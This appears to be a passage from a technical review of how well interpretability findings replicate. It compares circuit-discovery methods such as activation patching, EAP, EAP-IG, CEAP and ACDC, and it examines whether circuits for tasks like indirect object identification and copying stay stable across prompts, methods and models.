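Induction heads recur reliably, but researchers still disagree about how much they contribute to a model's wider abilities. Olsson and colleagues argued that these heads may account for most in-context learning, the ability to use information in the prompt. Their evidence was strong for small models without MLPs, where they ablated the heads, but mainly correlational for large ones. Aoyama and colleagues note that Yin and Steinhardt later attributed learning from examples in the prompt to a different set of heads.

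### Does the head have the role in the first place?

Before asking whether a role recurs, researchers need good evidence that the original head has it. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, separates four kinds of evidence that papers often treat as interchangeable:

- **Necessity.** Removing the head damages the behaviour.
- **Decodability.** A simple classifier can read the task from the head's activation.
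- **Reversibility.** After ablation, restoring the head's original activation in the same prompt repairs the damage.
- **Transfer.** Moving the activation into a prompt that asks for a different computation changes the answer accordingly.

Transfer is the strictest test. If a head signals addition, inserting its activation from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt should push the model towards the sum. The insertion could also change the answer for other reasons, so Quirke added controls, including activations from prompts that ask for the same computation as the target prompt. If these have the same effect, the activation carries general context.

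Quirke studied versions of Qwen, Llama and Mistral with 7 to 8 billion parameters on five kinds of short problem, such as adding times and comparing numbers. The full transfer test covered about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and problem type. The table shows four typical heads, and its last column gives the change in the score of the answer that the inserted computation would produce.

| Model and problem | Head | Damage repaired in the same prompt | Effect in a different prompt |
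|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, times | 0.0 | 82% | Scores move, but just as much in the controls |
| Llama, digits | 0.5 | 100% | +0.001 |
| Llama, comparisons | 8.11 | 95% | −0.21, the wrong direction |
| Mistral, dates | 25.12 | 102% | +0.001 |

All four heads are necessary and decodable, and restoring them repairs most or all of the damage. Despite this evidence, the controls count against calling head 0.0 in Qwen a time-addition head, because its activation has the same effect when it comes from a prompt that asks for the same computation. No head or group of heads that Quirke tested passed the transfer test cleanly.

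A failed transfer does not prove that the role is absent. To check that the method could work, Quirke added a direction known to encode a comparison task to Qwen's residual stream. The success rate rose from 27% to 80% when the prompt did not specify the task, but stayed at zero when the prompt explicitly specified the opposite task. The tests on heads required overriding a clear instruction, and the method may be too weak to do that. Several heads acting together, or an MLP, could also perform the role.

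These tests moved activations between prompts within one model. They do not measure replication after retraining, but they limit what a match between two retrained models can establish. If a head in each model attends to the same tokens and ablating it damages arithmetic, researchers have replicated the finding that a head of this kind is needed for arithmetic, but not the stronger claim that the head selects the operation.

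One of Quirke's checks did involve retraining. Three copies of a small model, trained with different seeds, all learned addition and subtraction modulo 10 perfectly. In one copy, a compact state in the residual stream encoded which operation to perform. Changing that state raised the rate of switching to the other operation from 4% to 94%, compared with 33% for the best random control. The other two copies did not form a strong state of this kind.

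## Does the same circuit come back when the data or the method changes?

Usually only part of the circuit comes back. Even in the same model, a new sample of prompts can change half of a circuit's edges, and a different scoring method can change nearly all of them. Because every run uses the same model, the edges can be compared directly, without first working out which ones correspond.

### How an algorithm finds a circuit

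Wang and colleagues traced the indirect object circuit largely by hand. Later methods automate the search by treating the model as a graph. The nodes are the input, the attention heads, the MLPs and the output, and an edge connects each node to every later node that reads from it. An algorithm scores the edges and keeps some of them.

Activation patching, applied to one edge at a time, gives each edge's exact score, which is the change in the metric when that edge takes its value from the altered prompt. According to Méloux and colleagues, this requires two forward passes per edge and prompt, so scoring all 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small on 1,000 prompts would take about 65 million passes.

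Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the same quantity from a gradient:

$$S_{\text{EAP}}(e) = \left(M_e(x_{\text{corr}}) - M_e(x)\right) \cdot \nabla_{M_e} Y(x)$$

As before, $x$ is the original prompt, $x_{\text{corr}}$ the altered one and $Y$ the metric, but $M_e$ is now the value on edge $e$. The gradient is the slope of the metric at the original prompt, and the formula treats it as constant between the edge's original and altered values. Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to score every edge.

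The assumption fails when the metric levels off. Suppose the metric rises with the edge's value up to 1 and stays flat after that, and the value is 3 on the original prompt and 0 on the altered one. Patching lowers the metric from 1 to 0, but the slope at 3 is zero, so EAP gives the edge a score of zero. EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) averages the slope over $K$ points $x^0, \dots, x^{K-1}$ on the way from the original input to the altered one:

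$$S_{\text{IG}}(e) = \left(M_e(x_{\text{corr}}) - M_e(x)\right) \cdot \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \nabla_{M_e} Y(x^k)$$

In the example, the slope is 0 for two thirds of the way and 1 for the rest. The average slope is 1/3, so the score is $-3 \times 1/3 = -1$, which matches the effect of patching.

ACDC, an algorithm that Conmy and colleagues published in 2023, prunes the graph by patching one edge at a time, working backwards from the output. If patching an edge changes the output by less than a set threshold, ACDC leaves that edge out of the circuit for all later tests. The order of the tests can therefore affect the result, and the method is slow on large models.

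EAP and EAP-IG only score edges, so they need a separate rule to turn the scores into a circuit. Wu and colleagues average each edge's score over the prompts, keep a target number of edges with the largest absolute averages, and then remove any edge that isn't on a path from the input to the output. With a target of 826 edges, this left 712 for one prompt and 754 for another.

### How a cut-off magnifies small changes

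Suppose two samples of prompts give six edges the average scores below, and the algorithm keeps the top four.

| Edge | First sample | Kept? | Second sample | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | Yes | 0.89 | Yes |
| B | 0.70 | Yes | 0.71 | Yes |
| C | 0.41 | Yes | 0.39 | No |
| D | 0.40 | Yes | 0.38 | No |
| E | 0.39 | No | 0.40 | Yes |
| F | 0.38 | No | 0.41 | Yes |

No score changes by more than 0.03, and the two sets of scores correlate above 0.99. Yet the circuits share only two of six edges, for a Jaccard index of 0.33. If the algorithm had kept only the top two edges, the index would have been 1, because B scores well above the edges ranked below it.

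Changing only the cut-offs can change a circuit, even if the scores stay the same. Parekh (2026), in *CIRCUS*, scored the connections between features once per prompt and then applied nine combinations of a feature cut-off and an edge cut-off. The nine circuits had an average index of 0.33 in Gemma-2-2B and 0.35 in Meta's Llama-3.2-1B. An ordinary change of cut-off would usually change the circuit less. Parekh deliberately paired strict feature cut-offs with lenient edge cut-offs and the reverse, because otherwise each stricter circuit would lie inside the more lenient one.

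The edges that appear in some settings but not others tend to be weak. In a grid of 25 settings, the edges found in every setting had about 70 times the average influence of those found in only one. Heads show a similar pattern. In Pythia 1B, *Spectral Probe-Circuits* finds an induction circuit of 3, 6 or 11 heads, depending on how strongly a head must favour the right token to qualify. Ablating only the three most selective heads produces 94% of the full effect. It is therefore safer to claim that Pythia 1B has a small induction circuit than to claim exactly which heads belong to it.

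### New samples of prompts

Méloux and colleagues first measured how much edge scores vary across prompts. They used exact patching to score every edge in GPT-2 small on each prompt separately, for the indirect object task and the greater-than task. In the greater-than task, the model has to continue a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. The standard deviation of an edge's score across prompts was often close to half its mean. With EAP, which approximates exact patching, it often exceeded the mean, so the approximation adds noise to scores that already vary.

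An average score can still be useful when scores vary between prompts. If the prompts are independent, the relative error of an average over $n$ of them is the standard deviation divided by the mean and by $\sqrt{n}$. With 100 prompts, that is about 5% for a typical exact score and 10% or more for many EAP scores. Errors of this size matter mainly for edges near the cut-off. More data should therefore make circuits more stable. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) found this in vision transformers, where stability rose steadily with the number of images. Edges that start at attention heads were the least stable.

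Méloux and colleagues then tested whole circuits found with EAP-IG. They used GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version, and added a third task, subject–verb agreement, in which the model chooses between singular and plural verbs. They varied the data by drawing 100 new datasets from the existing prompts, with repeats (bootstrap resampling), by using newly generated datasets of the same kind, and by paraphrasing the prompts. The table gives the average Jaccard index between pairs of circuits.

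| Task and model | Bootstrap | New datasets | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Indirect object, Llama | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Indirect object, Llama Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Greater-than, Llama | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Greater-than, Llama Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Agreement, GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | Not tested |
| Agreement, Llama | 0.66 | 0.80 | Not tested |
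| Agreement, Llama Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | Not tested |
| **Average** | **0.56** | **0.79** | **0.80** |

GPT-2 small's perfect score on agreement comes from a circuit with a single edge. That score is also the only bootstrap result above 0.8, the study's tentative threshold for a stable circuit.

Circuits agree less across bootstrap datasets than across new datasets, which is surprising because bootstrap datasets reuse the same prompts and so should differ less from one another. Méloux and colleagues suggest that individual edges fluctuate with sampling noise while the general mechanism survives changes in the prompts. That explanation seems incomplete, because new datasets bring sampling noise too.

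The gap in overlap may have little to do with the type of resampling, because the bootstrap and new-dataset experiments evidently produced circuits of very different quality. Circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model give different answers. For Llama on the indirect object task, it was 0.66 in the bootstrap experiment and 0.15 with new datasets. The averages also cover different tasks. Without the agreement task, which has no paraphrase result, they are 0.43, 0.75 and 0.80.

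The Llama circuits were less stable than those of GPT-2 small under bootstrap resampling, and Méloux and colleagues take this as a sign that circuit discovery becomes harder in more capable models. The evidence for a trend with size is weak, because the models come from two families and many of the Llama circuits reproduced the model's behaviour poorly. On the agreement task, they disagreed with the full model on at least about three quarters of prompts. Their instability shows that this pipeline worked badly on Llama, but a better circuit in the same model might be more repeatable.

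Results that pool many edges can be steadier than the edges themselves. *CircuitSteer* (2026) found circuits of features in Gemma-2-2B, averaged the features' directions in each layer, and used the averages to steer the model away from an unwanted behaviour. Two draws of example prompts gave these results:

| Behaviour | Edges (Jaccard) | Features (Jaccard) | Steering directions (cosine) |
|---|---|---|---|
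| Toxic text | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Sycophancy | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.97 |

A cosine and a Jaccard index aren't directly comparable, and averaging would smooth out differences regardless of the features. But the effect on behaviour also barely changed between draws. Sycophancy had the less stable circuit but the more stable directions, so edge overlap was a poor guide to whether the steering would replicate.

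### A different method on the same data

Changing the analysis can alter the circuit more than changing the prompts does. Méloux and colleagues ran seven configurations of the EAP family on the same data, varying the estimator, the way of combining scores over prompts (sum or median) and the replacement value for a patched edge. They compared each circuit with the most typical of the seven. The table shows four of the lowest overlaps. The number of shared edges is calculated from the circuit sizes and the overlap index, and the last column shows what the index would be if the larger circuit contained the whole of the smaller one.

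| Model and task | Typical circuit | Other circuit | Shared edges | Jaccard index | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Instruct, greater-than | 28 edges | 10 edges | 3 | 0.086 | 0.36 |
| Llama Instruct, indirect object | 6 edges | 9 edges | 1 | 0.071 | 0.67 |
| GPT-2 small, indirect object | 20 edges | 5 edges | 1 | 0.042 | 0.25 |
| Llama, indirect object | 7 edges | 448 edges | 7 | 0.016 | 0.016 |

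The last row has the lowest index, even though the larger circuit contains all seven edges of the smaller one. Both estimators select those seven edges but differ in how many others they include. In the first three rows, the methods do select different edges, although circuits this small would almost never share even one edge by chance. Some tasks are also less sensitive; for Llama Instruct on the agreement task, no configuration fell below 0.53.

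The study also varied the methods and the resampling together for the greater-than task in GPT-2 small. The 330 resulting circuits contained only 464 of the graph's 32,491 edges, about 1.4%. About half of these 464 edges appeared in at least 10% of circuits, and only a handful, including the edge from head 9.9 to the output, appeared in more than 80%. The circuits thus come from the same small part of the graph but differ in which of its edges they include. On the indirect object task, where Mahale varied seven analysis choices at once, the median pair of circuits shared 4% of their edges.

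The choice of replacement value changes what an experiment measures, because an edge that matters when the input is slightly altered need not matter when the input is unrecognisable. When Méloux and colleagues created the altered prompts by adding random noise to the input, the selected edges changed with the strength of the noise. The results were most erratic at an amplitude of about 0.2, in a range from 0.01 to 5.

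A hobbyist's experiment, posted on an online forum in 2026, shows how the choice of replacement value can reverse a conclusion about a single head. The author had found a sparse autoencoder feature in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B that responds to repeated words, and wanted to know which head drives it. Setting the output of head 3 to zero cut the feature's activation by 57%, which suggested a simple circuit in which one head drives the feature. Replacing the output with its average instead raised the activation by 7%. A likely reason is that an output of exactly zero never occurs in training, so the model reacts unpredictably to it, whereas using the average removes only the head's variation. The author cautions that the effect sizes come from one run on one layer of one model, and did not try replacing the output with values from other prompts. The result with the average could also mean that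 other heads compensate for head 3, so it doesn't prove that the head is irrelevant.

### A less noisy estimator

Wu and colleagues trace some of the instability to a flaw in EAP-IG. It gives every step between the two inputs equal weight, although the value on an edge may change a lot in one step and hardly at all in another. Their method, conductance-based EAP (CEAP), multiplies each slope by the change that actually occurs in that step:

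$$S_{\text{CEAP}}(e) = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \left(M_e(x^{k+1}) - M_e(x^k)\right) \cdot \nabla_{M_e} Y(x^k)$$

They construct a case where the difference matters. The output is the sum of two branches, and the input moves in three equal steps.

| Branch | Change in each step | Slope in each step | EAP-IG | CEAP | Effect of patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1/3, 1, 1/3 | 1, 0, 1 | 1.11 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
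| Second | 1, 1, 1 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The first branch changes most in the middle step, when the output doesn't depend on it. EAP-IG multiplies that branch's total change (5/3) by its average slope (2/3) and ranks it above the second branch, although patching the first branch has a smaller effect. CEAP gets both the sizes and the order of the effects right.

They prove that CEAP always ranks branches correctly when the output is a simple sum of them. The residual stream is such a sum, but later layers process it further, so the theorem doesn't cover a whole transformer.

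To test CEAP, Wu and colleagues drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000 and compared the resulting circuits in two GPT-2 and two Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. CEAP's circuits were not consistently more faithful than EAP-IG's, but they overlapped about as much or more across samples, so some of the noise in earlier results came from the estimator.

### Different wordings, different circuits

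A better estimator cannot remove variation that exists in the model. To look for such variation, Wu and colleagues identified a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts that tested the same skill with different sentence templates. On the agreement task in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between groups. Circuits also differed between templates on the other tasks and in Pythia-160M.

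A circuit found on one prompt can fail on another. The circuits for "The senators like to watch television shows and" and "The teachers the parent" had 712 and 754 edges, with an overlap of 0.13. On the second prompt, the full model gave the right verb form a probability 0.12 higher than the wrong one. With only that prompt's own circuit active, the right form still led by 0.07, but with only the first prompt's circuit active, the wrong form led by 0.22.

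The two studies measured different things, which may explain why this result seems to conflict with the overlap of 0.80 under paraphrase. Méloux and colleagues averaged scores over whole datasets. If each dataset mixes templates in similar proportions, the averages can agree even when individual templates use different circuits, so an averaged circuit may replicate well without accurately describing any single prompt. They also did not paraphrase the agreement task, which has the clearest split.

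Other evidence is consistent with a shared core and a variable remainder. Makou and colleagues found that edges common to every type of input they tested were much more stable across fresh draws of prompts than edges specific to some types, which appeared in only one or two of three draws. Overlap does not show whether circuits with different edges carry out the same computation.

Wu and colleagues conclude that it may be impossible to find a complete circuit for a task, because people can phrase a task in endless ways. They also tested models trained to have mostly zero weights, hoping that fewer connections would make different prompt templates share a circuit. On a task about closing quotation marks in code, the circuits for different templates overlapped slightly less in these sparse models (0.31 to 0.34 on average) than in ordinary ones (0.37 to 0.38).

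The data don't fully support the pessimistic conclusion. Two groups of templates could mean two circuits, which researchers could describe separately, and nobody has shown that the number of circuits keeps growing as more templates are added.

### Certified circuits

Another way to handle instability is to leave out the components that fluctuate. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) does this with any discovery algorithm. The method deletes each example from the dataset with probability $p_{\text{del}}$, runs the algorithm on what remains, and repeats the process 1,000 times. A component enters the certified circuit if the evidence shows that its probability of selection exceeds a threshold $\tau$, such as 0.95. It is certified as outside the circuit if that probability is below $1 - \tau$. Otherwise, the method abstains and leaves the component out.

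The procedure comes with a guarantee for any combination of up to $r$ insertions, deletions or substitutions of examples, where

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p_{\text{del}}} \right\rfloor$$

For images, Anani and colleagues use $\tau = 0.95$ and $p_{\text{del}} = 0.6$, which gives $r = 1$. Their proof guarantees that a majority of runs would still select each certified component after one edit, which is weaker than their claim that the circuit is provably unchanged. An edit can affect the outcome only when the deletion step fails to remove it, so $r$ edits shift a component's probability of selection by at most $1 - p_{\text{del}}^{\,r}$. For one edit, that is 0.4, so a probability of 0.95 could fall to 0.55. The component would then miss the 0.95 threshold, and a circuit certified afresh on the edited data could lose it.

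A larger guarantee requires a higher deletion probability. For the greater-than task in GPT-2 small, the study reports $r = 50$ with 100 prompts and a deletion probability of 0.99. Each deletion leaves one prompt on average, and about 37% leave none. The guarantee then applies to the result of a vote among circuits found from one or two prompts each, and that result may differ from the circuit found from all 100 prompts.

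For image models, Anani and colleagues ran the full procedure 40 times for each of 100 classes in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and found an average overlap index of 0.973. Even the least stable classes stayed above 0.95. But every run used the same images, and only the random deletions changed. With 1,000 deletions per run, the votes should be nearly identical, so the figure mainly shows that 1,000 deletions are enough for a stable result. It is not comparable with the 0.56 for language models, which came from changing the data. The units were also coarser, since these circuits consist of channels in a network that has 3,840. Two random circuits, each with a third of the channels, would have an overlap index of about 0.2.

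In a harder test from the same study, Anani and colleagues rediscovered circuits on unusual or altered images. Certified circuits generally overlapped more with the originals than ordinary ones did. On familiar prompts in GPT-2 small, certified circuits matched the accuracy of ordinary EAP-IG circuits with 38% to 75% fewer edges, so at least some of the discarded edges were unnecessary for the task.

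### Repeatable but wrong

As with sparse autoencoders, a repeatable result need not be correct. In the example of the metric that levels off, EAP would give the edge a score of zero on every similar prompt, so the score would have no variance and the edge would always be missing from the circuit. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that an algorithm could achieve perfect overlap by always choosing the same edges regardless of the task, so they also check faithfulness.

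Faithfulness estimates have sampling noise. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) measured how much two estimates for the same circuit can differ when only the 200 test prompts change. On sequence completion, the gap was between 2.8 and 7.5 percentage points, and some other tasks had larger gaps. The paper therefore compares any loss of faithfulness on a new prompt variant with this noise before treating the loss as a failure to transfer.

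A circuit can also be accurate without being faithful to the model. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen to fool image classifiers, the full model was right 7% of the time and the certified circuits 94%. A circuit that succeeds where the model fails isn't reproducing the model's behaviour on those images, though Anani and colleagues interpret the result as evidence that their circuits isolate the concept and drop misleading cues. They tested each circuit only on images of its own class, so a crocodile circuit would score perfectly if it answered "crocodile" to everything. Running it on other animals would show whether it can distinguish them from crocodiles. Anani and colleagues warn against reading certified circuits as complete accounts of a model.

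Better evidence comes from an intervention that played no part in selecting the circuit. Parekh kept only the edges that survived every cut-off, then moved the activations of their features from one prompt into another with a different answer. This shifted the output 57% as far as moving every feature that any cut-off had selected, compared with 20% for the same number of random features, so the stable circuit does affect the answer. However, on 44 of 50 prompts in Gemma-2-2B, at least one cut-off gave a circuit of the same size that retained more of the total influence, though a researcher could identify it only by comparing all the cut-offs afterwards.

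## When two circuits differ, are they different mechanisms?

Two circuits with different edges may carry out the same computation, because a language model can often send the same information along several routes. In that case, a claim about what the edges do together replicates even though a claim about the edges themselves does not. Makou and colleagues provide good evidence of this for a simple copying task. Mahale argues that circuits for indirect object identification are not interchangeable in this way, because two circuits rarely fail on the same prompts. But the copying circuits also rarely fail on the same prompts, so comparing failures does not show whether two circuits use the same mechanism.

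### How one mechanism can yield many circuits

Suppose head P has to pass a signal to head Q, and either a direct edge or a route through an MLP is enough to carry it. A pruning algorithm such as ACDC tries removing the direct edge first and discards it because the output changes by less than a small threshold. It then has to keep the MLP route, because nothing else carries the signal. On a slightly different batch of prompts, removing the direct edge might change the output just enough to exceed the threshold. The algorithm would then keep the direct edge and could discard the MLP route. Both circuits work, but the edges they share include neither route and would fail on their own.

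Backup heads, such as those that take over from the name movers in GPT-2 small, create the same ambiguity. Makou and colleagues, drawing on work by Heimersheim and Nanda, explain that the direction of patching also matters. If either of two parts is sufficient for a behaviour, inserting altered values for one part into the original run changes nothing, so this method finds neither. Restoring either part in an altered run repairs the behaviour, so the reverse method finds both. If the behaviour needs both parts, the first method finds both and the second finds neither.

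More data would not remove this ambiguity. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data would fix its value. Méloux and colleagues point out that an edge's effect for a single input is identifiable, but circuit discovery combines many such effects into one sparse circuit. Earlier in 2025, the same researchers and Maniu had tested whether the result is unique. As Makou and colleagues describe the study, the researchers trained small MLPs on Boolean functions, which turn true-or-false inputs into a true-or-false output, and listed every explanation that met the field's usual criteria. They used two strategies, finding a circuit and then interpreting it, and proposing an algorithm and then looking for it in the network.

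Neither strategy gave a unique answer. Several circuits reproduced the network without error, a single circuit had several valid interpretations, and several algorithms matched the network under intervention. The number of valid explanations grew steeply with network size.

A claim about an algorithm is safe if several circuits run that same algorithm, but not if several algorithms fit the same network. For example, a network that detects whether exactly one of two inputs is true could compute "at least one, but not both" or "the first without the second, or the second without the first". The two rules agree on all four possible inputs, so only evidence about the intermediate steps can separate them, and in these toy networks even interventions often left several candidates. So even when a claim is about function instead of parts, the evidence may not settle it.

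### Seventy-five circuits for copying

Makou and colleagues chose a task that leaves little room for a second algorithm. Each prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten other words and then the first five again, and the model has to produce the target. The words in a prompt come from one of four bands, grouped by frequency in the training data, or from a control mixture of all four. Typical words occur about twice per million tokens in the lowest band and about 100 times in the highest. The researchers ran ACDC on three new samples of prompts for each of these five conditions in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

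Different bands gave different circuits, but so did repeating the analysis within a band. The table shows the average Jaccard index between pairs of circuits. The last column is the chance level, calculated from the circuit sizes.

| Model | Share of edges kept | Same band, new draw | Different bands | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 30.9% | 0.795 | 0.763 | 0.18 |
| Pythia-160M | 12.3% | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.07 |
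| Pythia-410M | 4.4% | 0.446 | 0.430 | 0.02 |
| Pythia-1B | 9.1% | 0.478 | 0.465 | 0.05 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2.8% | 0.385 | 0.366 | 0.01 |

The gap between bands is small but statistically reliable. A researcher who compared only the edges could conclude that the model has partly separate mechanisms for rare and common words.

To test that conclusion, Makou and colleagues started from a strict core, the edges found in all five conditions. They added the edges specific to one condition and measured how much accuracy rose on that condition and on the others. If the added edges did specialised work, they would help mainly at home. Transfer efficiency expresses this as

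$$\mathrm{TE} = \frac{\text{average gain on the other conditions}}{\text{gain on the home condition}}$$

| Model | Strict core's share of full-circuit accuracy | Gain at home (points) | Gain elsewhere (points) | TE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 71% | 12.2 | 9.9 | 81% |
| Pythia-160M | 67% | 30.4 | 28.2 | 93% |
| Pythia-410M | 53% | 45.0 | 43.4 | 96% |
| Pythia-1B | 45% | 51.3 | 48.5 | 94% |
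| Pythia-1.4B | 14% | 75.6 | 73.3 | 97% |

The same number of random edges added only 1 to 3 points. The paper defines the edges it added as those found in only one condition. However, they seem to include every edge outside the core, even those that two, three or four conditions share, because in every model their gain in their own condition equals the whole gap between the core and the complete circuit. If so, the table shows that whole circuits carry over between bands. A separate analysis suggests that edges unique to one condition add almost nothing.

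The strict core does badly in the largest model, as the two-route example would predict. A looser core, made up of edges found in at least three of the five conditions, recovers at least 99% of circuit performance in every model above 70 million parameters. Circuits from different draws also differ in accuracy by at most 2% on one another's test prompts, even in Pythia-1.4B, where only about a quarter of edges recur in all three draws.

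The more stable parts are also those that researchers would expect to do the copying. All 25 heads in Pythia-1.4B that attend to the answer, as induction heads do, belong to the strict core. Edges unique to one condition come disproportionately from heads that attend to the first token or spread their attention widely. EAP-IG ranks most of these edges too low to be included in a circuit of the same size.

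Makou and colleagues leave open whether the model contains several independent pathways, but one of their results counts against fully separate ones. When they removed a circuit's edges and kept the rest of the model, accuracy fell to zero in 69 of 75 cases and to 0.44% in the others. A complete second pathway would have kept working. The redundancy more likely consists of local alternative routes between steps that every circuit needs.

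Circuits performed 1.6 to 2.9 points better in the setting where they were found than in other settings. Makou and colleagues attribute this advantage to how they replaced the missing edges, because it disappeared when they used zeros. This evidence is weaker for the three largest models, which could barely do the task with zeros. With average values, the advantage in those models was larger, at 5 to 7 points, but too variable to be statistically significant.

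The other weak point is an experiment that swapped residual-stream activations between prompts from different bands. After the swap, the four larger models gave the other prompt's answer at least 94% of the time, and the band made almost no difference. But in three of the five models, the swap came after the last layer, at the position that produces the answer. It replaced everything the output depends on, so it would have succeeded however the model had computed each band's answer.

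### Scoring components instead of edges

Most studies would have missed the strict core's failure because they score whole components, which keeps connections outside the circuit active. In Pythia-1.4B, the strict core gets 12% of prompts right when only its own edges are active and about 97% when its components keep all their outputs. Scoring whole components therefore inflates accuracy by 85 points in this model, compared with 22 points in Pythia-70M.

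Component scoring is a reasonable test of the claim that certain heads and MLPs are sufficient with their normal connections. But even that claim may be uninformative, since the circuits use 85% of all heads in the smallest model and 44% in the largest. Component scoring can also make two circuits identical when they have the same components but different edges, which hides the differences a comparison of circuits is meant to explain.

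### Would the tests notice two real mechanisms?

A finding of no difference is convincing only if the method can detect one. Makou and colleagues therefore built a task with two known mechanisms. A cue at the start of each prompt determines whether a small transformer should copy a token from the prompt or ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table. They trained ten four-layer models that differed only in training seed, and seven learned both rules.

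Before looking for circuits, they checked that the rules used different parts. In six of the seven models, ablating the attention heads after the first layer damaged copying but not the memorised answers, and ablating the MLPs in those layers did the reverse. They then applied the same circuit analysis to these six:

| Comparison | Same rule, new draw | Different rules |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard index | 0.79 | 0.21 (0.14 expected from circuit size) |
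| Accuracy after transfer | Almost unchanged | 58% |
| Transfer efficiency | Not applicable | −6% |

The score compares the two rules' answers, so 58% is close to guessing. The analysis can therefore detect separate mechanisms, at least when one depends on attention and the other on MLPs. The control doesn't test mechanisms that share most of their components, which would be harder to tell apart.

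A smaller replication used subject–verb agreement, with prompts such as "The curtains near the scaffold". Circuits again transferred well between frequency bands, with an efficiency of 94% to 99%, but every prompt followed the same template. When Wu and colleagues changed the template in GPT-2 small, the circuit from one prompt favoured the wrong verb form on another. The two results are compatible if the model uses the same mechanism when only the words change but can use a different one when the sentence structure changes.

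Shared parts don't prove a shared mechanism either. Makou and colleagues cite Franco and others, who found that a name mover head can keep its role while carrying different internal signals for different templates.

### Why do Mahale's circuits disagree?

The two studies differ in several ways that could explain why Mahale's circuits agreed hardly more than chance.

| | Makou and colleagues | Mahale |
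|---|---|---|
| Task | Copying | Indirect object identification |
| Models | Five Pythia models | GPT-2 small |
| What varied | Word frequency and draw of prompts | Seven analysis choices |
| Discovery method | ACDC | Gradient-based methods |
| Circuit size | 2.8% to 31% of edges | 0.03% to 31% of edges |
| Circuit accuracy | 88% to 96% above 70M | 51% to 95% |
| Raw agreement | 78% to 93% above 70M | 60% |
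| Cohen's kappa | Near 0 within a band, 0.15 to 0.27 between bands | 0.015 |

The last row removes much of the apparent conflict. Kappa is also low for the copying circuits, although they transfer well. Circuits with the same accuracies but unrelated errors would agree on about 79% to 93% of prompts, so the copying circuits' high raw agreement is not evidence of a shared mechanism.

Strangely, copying circuits from different bands make more similar errors than circuits from the same band. This may be because the test prompts were mismatched. Two circuits from the same band come from different draws, and each draw has its own test set. If the analysis paired the prompts in the two sets by position, kappa would be near zero however similar the circuits were.

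Mahale took the agreement measures from Makou and colleagues, and the seed in that study selects the prompts. The paper doesn't say whether both circuits in each pair used the same prompts. If they didn't, only about a fifth of the pairs would have shared a seed, and about a tenth would have shared both a seed and a prompt variant. An average kappa of 0.015 could then correspond to about 0.07 to 0.15 among the matched pairs, which would still be low but closer to the copying result.

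Small circuits explain part of the disagreement. A third of Mahale's circuits have only 10 edges, so more than half of all pairs include at least one of these. The smallest circuits are right about 51% of the time, which is little better than guessing between the two names. Two such circuits have low agreement because neither does the task, so their disagreement is not evidence of different mechanisms.

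At the other extreme, kappa fails because the circuits make too few errors. If one circuit gets every prompt right, its kappa with any circuit that makes mistakes is zero. Mahale's largest circuits average 95% accuracy, and the copying circuits above 70M make only about 8 to 27 errors each on 225 prompts. The medium-sized circuits are the best evidence for Mahale's view, since they avoid both problems and their kappa is still below 0.05.

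Two circuits may make unrelated errors even if they capture the same mechanism, because a circuit's errors depend partly on what the researcher has removed. For example, they could keep the same essential steps but lose different minor edges, and so fail on different prompts. Conversely, two different mechanisms could fail on the same prompts because those prompts are hard.

The discovery method could also contribute to the differences between circuits. On the copying task, EAP-IG circuits in the four larger models reached only 2% to 15% of the full model's accuracy, while ACDC circuits of the same size reached 79% to 99%. Mahale's methods are gradient-based, like EAP-IG. Many of the circuits may therefore be poor descriptions of the same mechanism, but this doesn't explain the low kappa among the large, accurate circuits.

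Finally, the task itself may matter. Copying random words has one obvious solution, whereas GPT-2 small has name movers, backups and heads that suppress names, and different analysis choices may pick out different combinations of them. Mahale's result is good evidence against the claim that any two discovered circuits behave identically, but much weaker evidence that the circuits are different mechanisms, because the study didn't test whether a core shared by most of the accurate circuits could do the task.

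### An experiment that could decide

The easiest step is to recompute kappa in both studies using only pairs of circuits tested on the same prompts. Mahale planned a replication on Pythia-160M, which Makou and colleagues studied, but had not run it when the paper appeared in August 2026. The replication would remove the difference in models but not the differences in task and method.

A decisive experiment would apply both discovery methods to both tasks in one model. It would compare circuits of equal size that each reach, say, 80% of the model's accuracy with only their own edges active. Researchers would run every circuit on the same prompts, with the same replacement values for missing edges, and compare the logit difference on each prompt rather than only whether the answer was right. They would also run each circuit twice with different replacement values to measure how well it agrees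 with itself, since that limits how closely two circuits can be expected to agree.

The next step would be to remove edges from the full model. Makou and colleagues note that only ablating several circuits could show whether the model has multiple pathways. For circuits A and B, the possible explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Remove edges found only in A | Remove edges found only in B | Remove both sets |
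|---|---|---|---|
| Interchangeable routes | Little damage | Little damage | Severe damage |
| Edges selected by noise | Little damage | Little damage | Little damage |
| Different mechanisms for different prompts | Damage on some prompts | Damage on other prompts | Damage on both groups |

Other backup routes could hide the damage in the first row, so the researchers would have to repeat the test with more than two circuits. They could check the whole procedure on the small models trained with two rules, where they already know which circuits should differ.

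## Do claims about layers and layer bands hold better?

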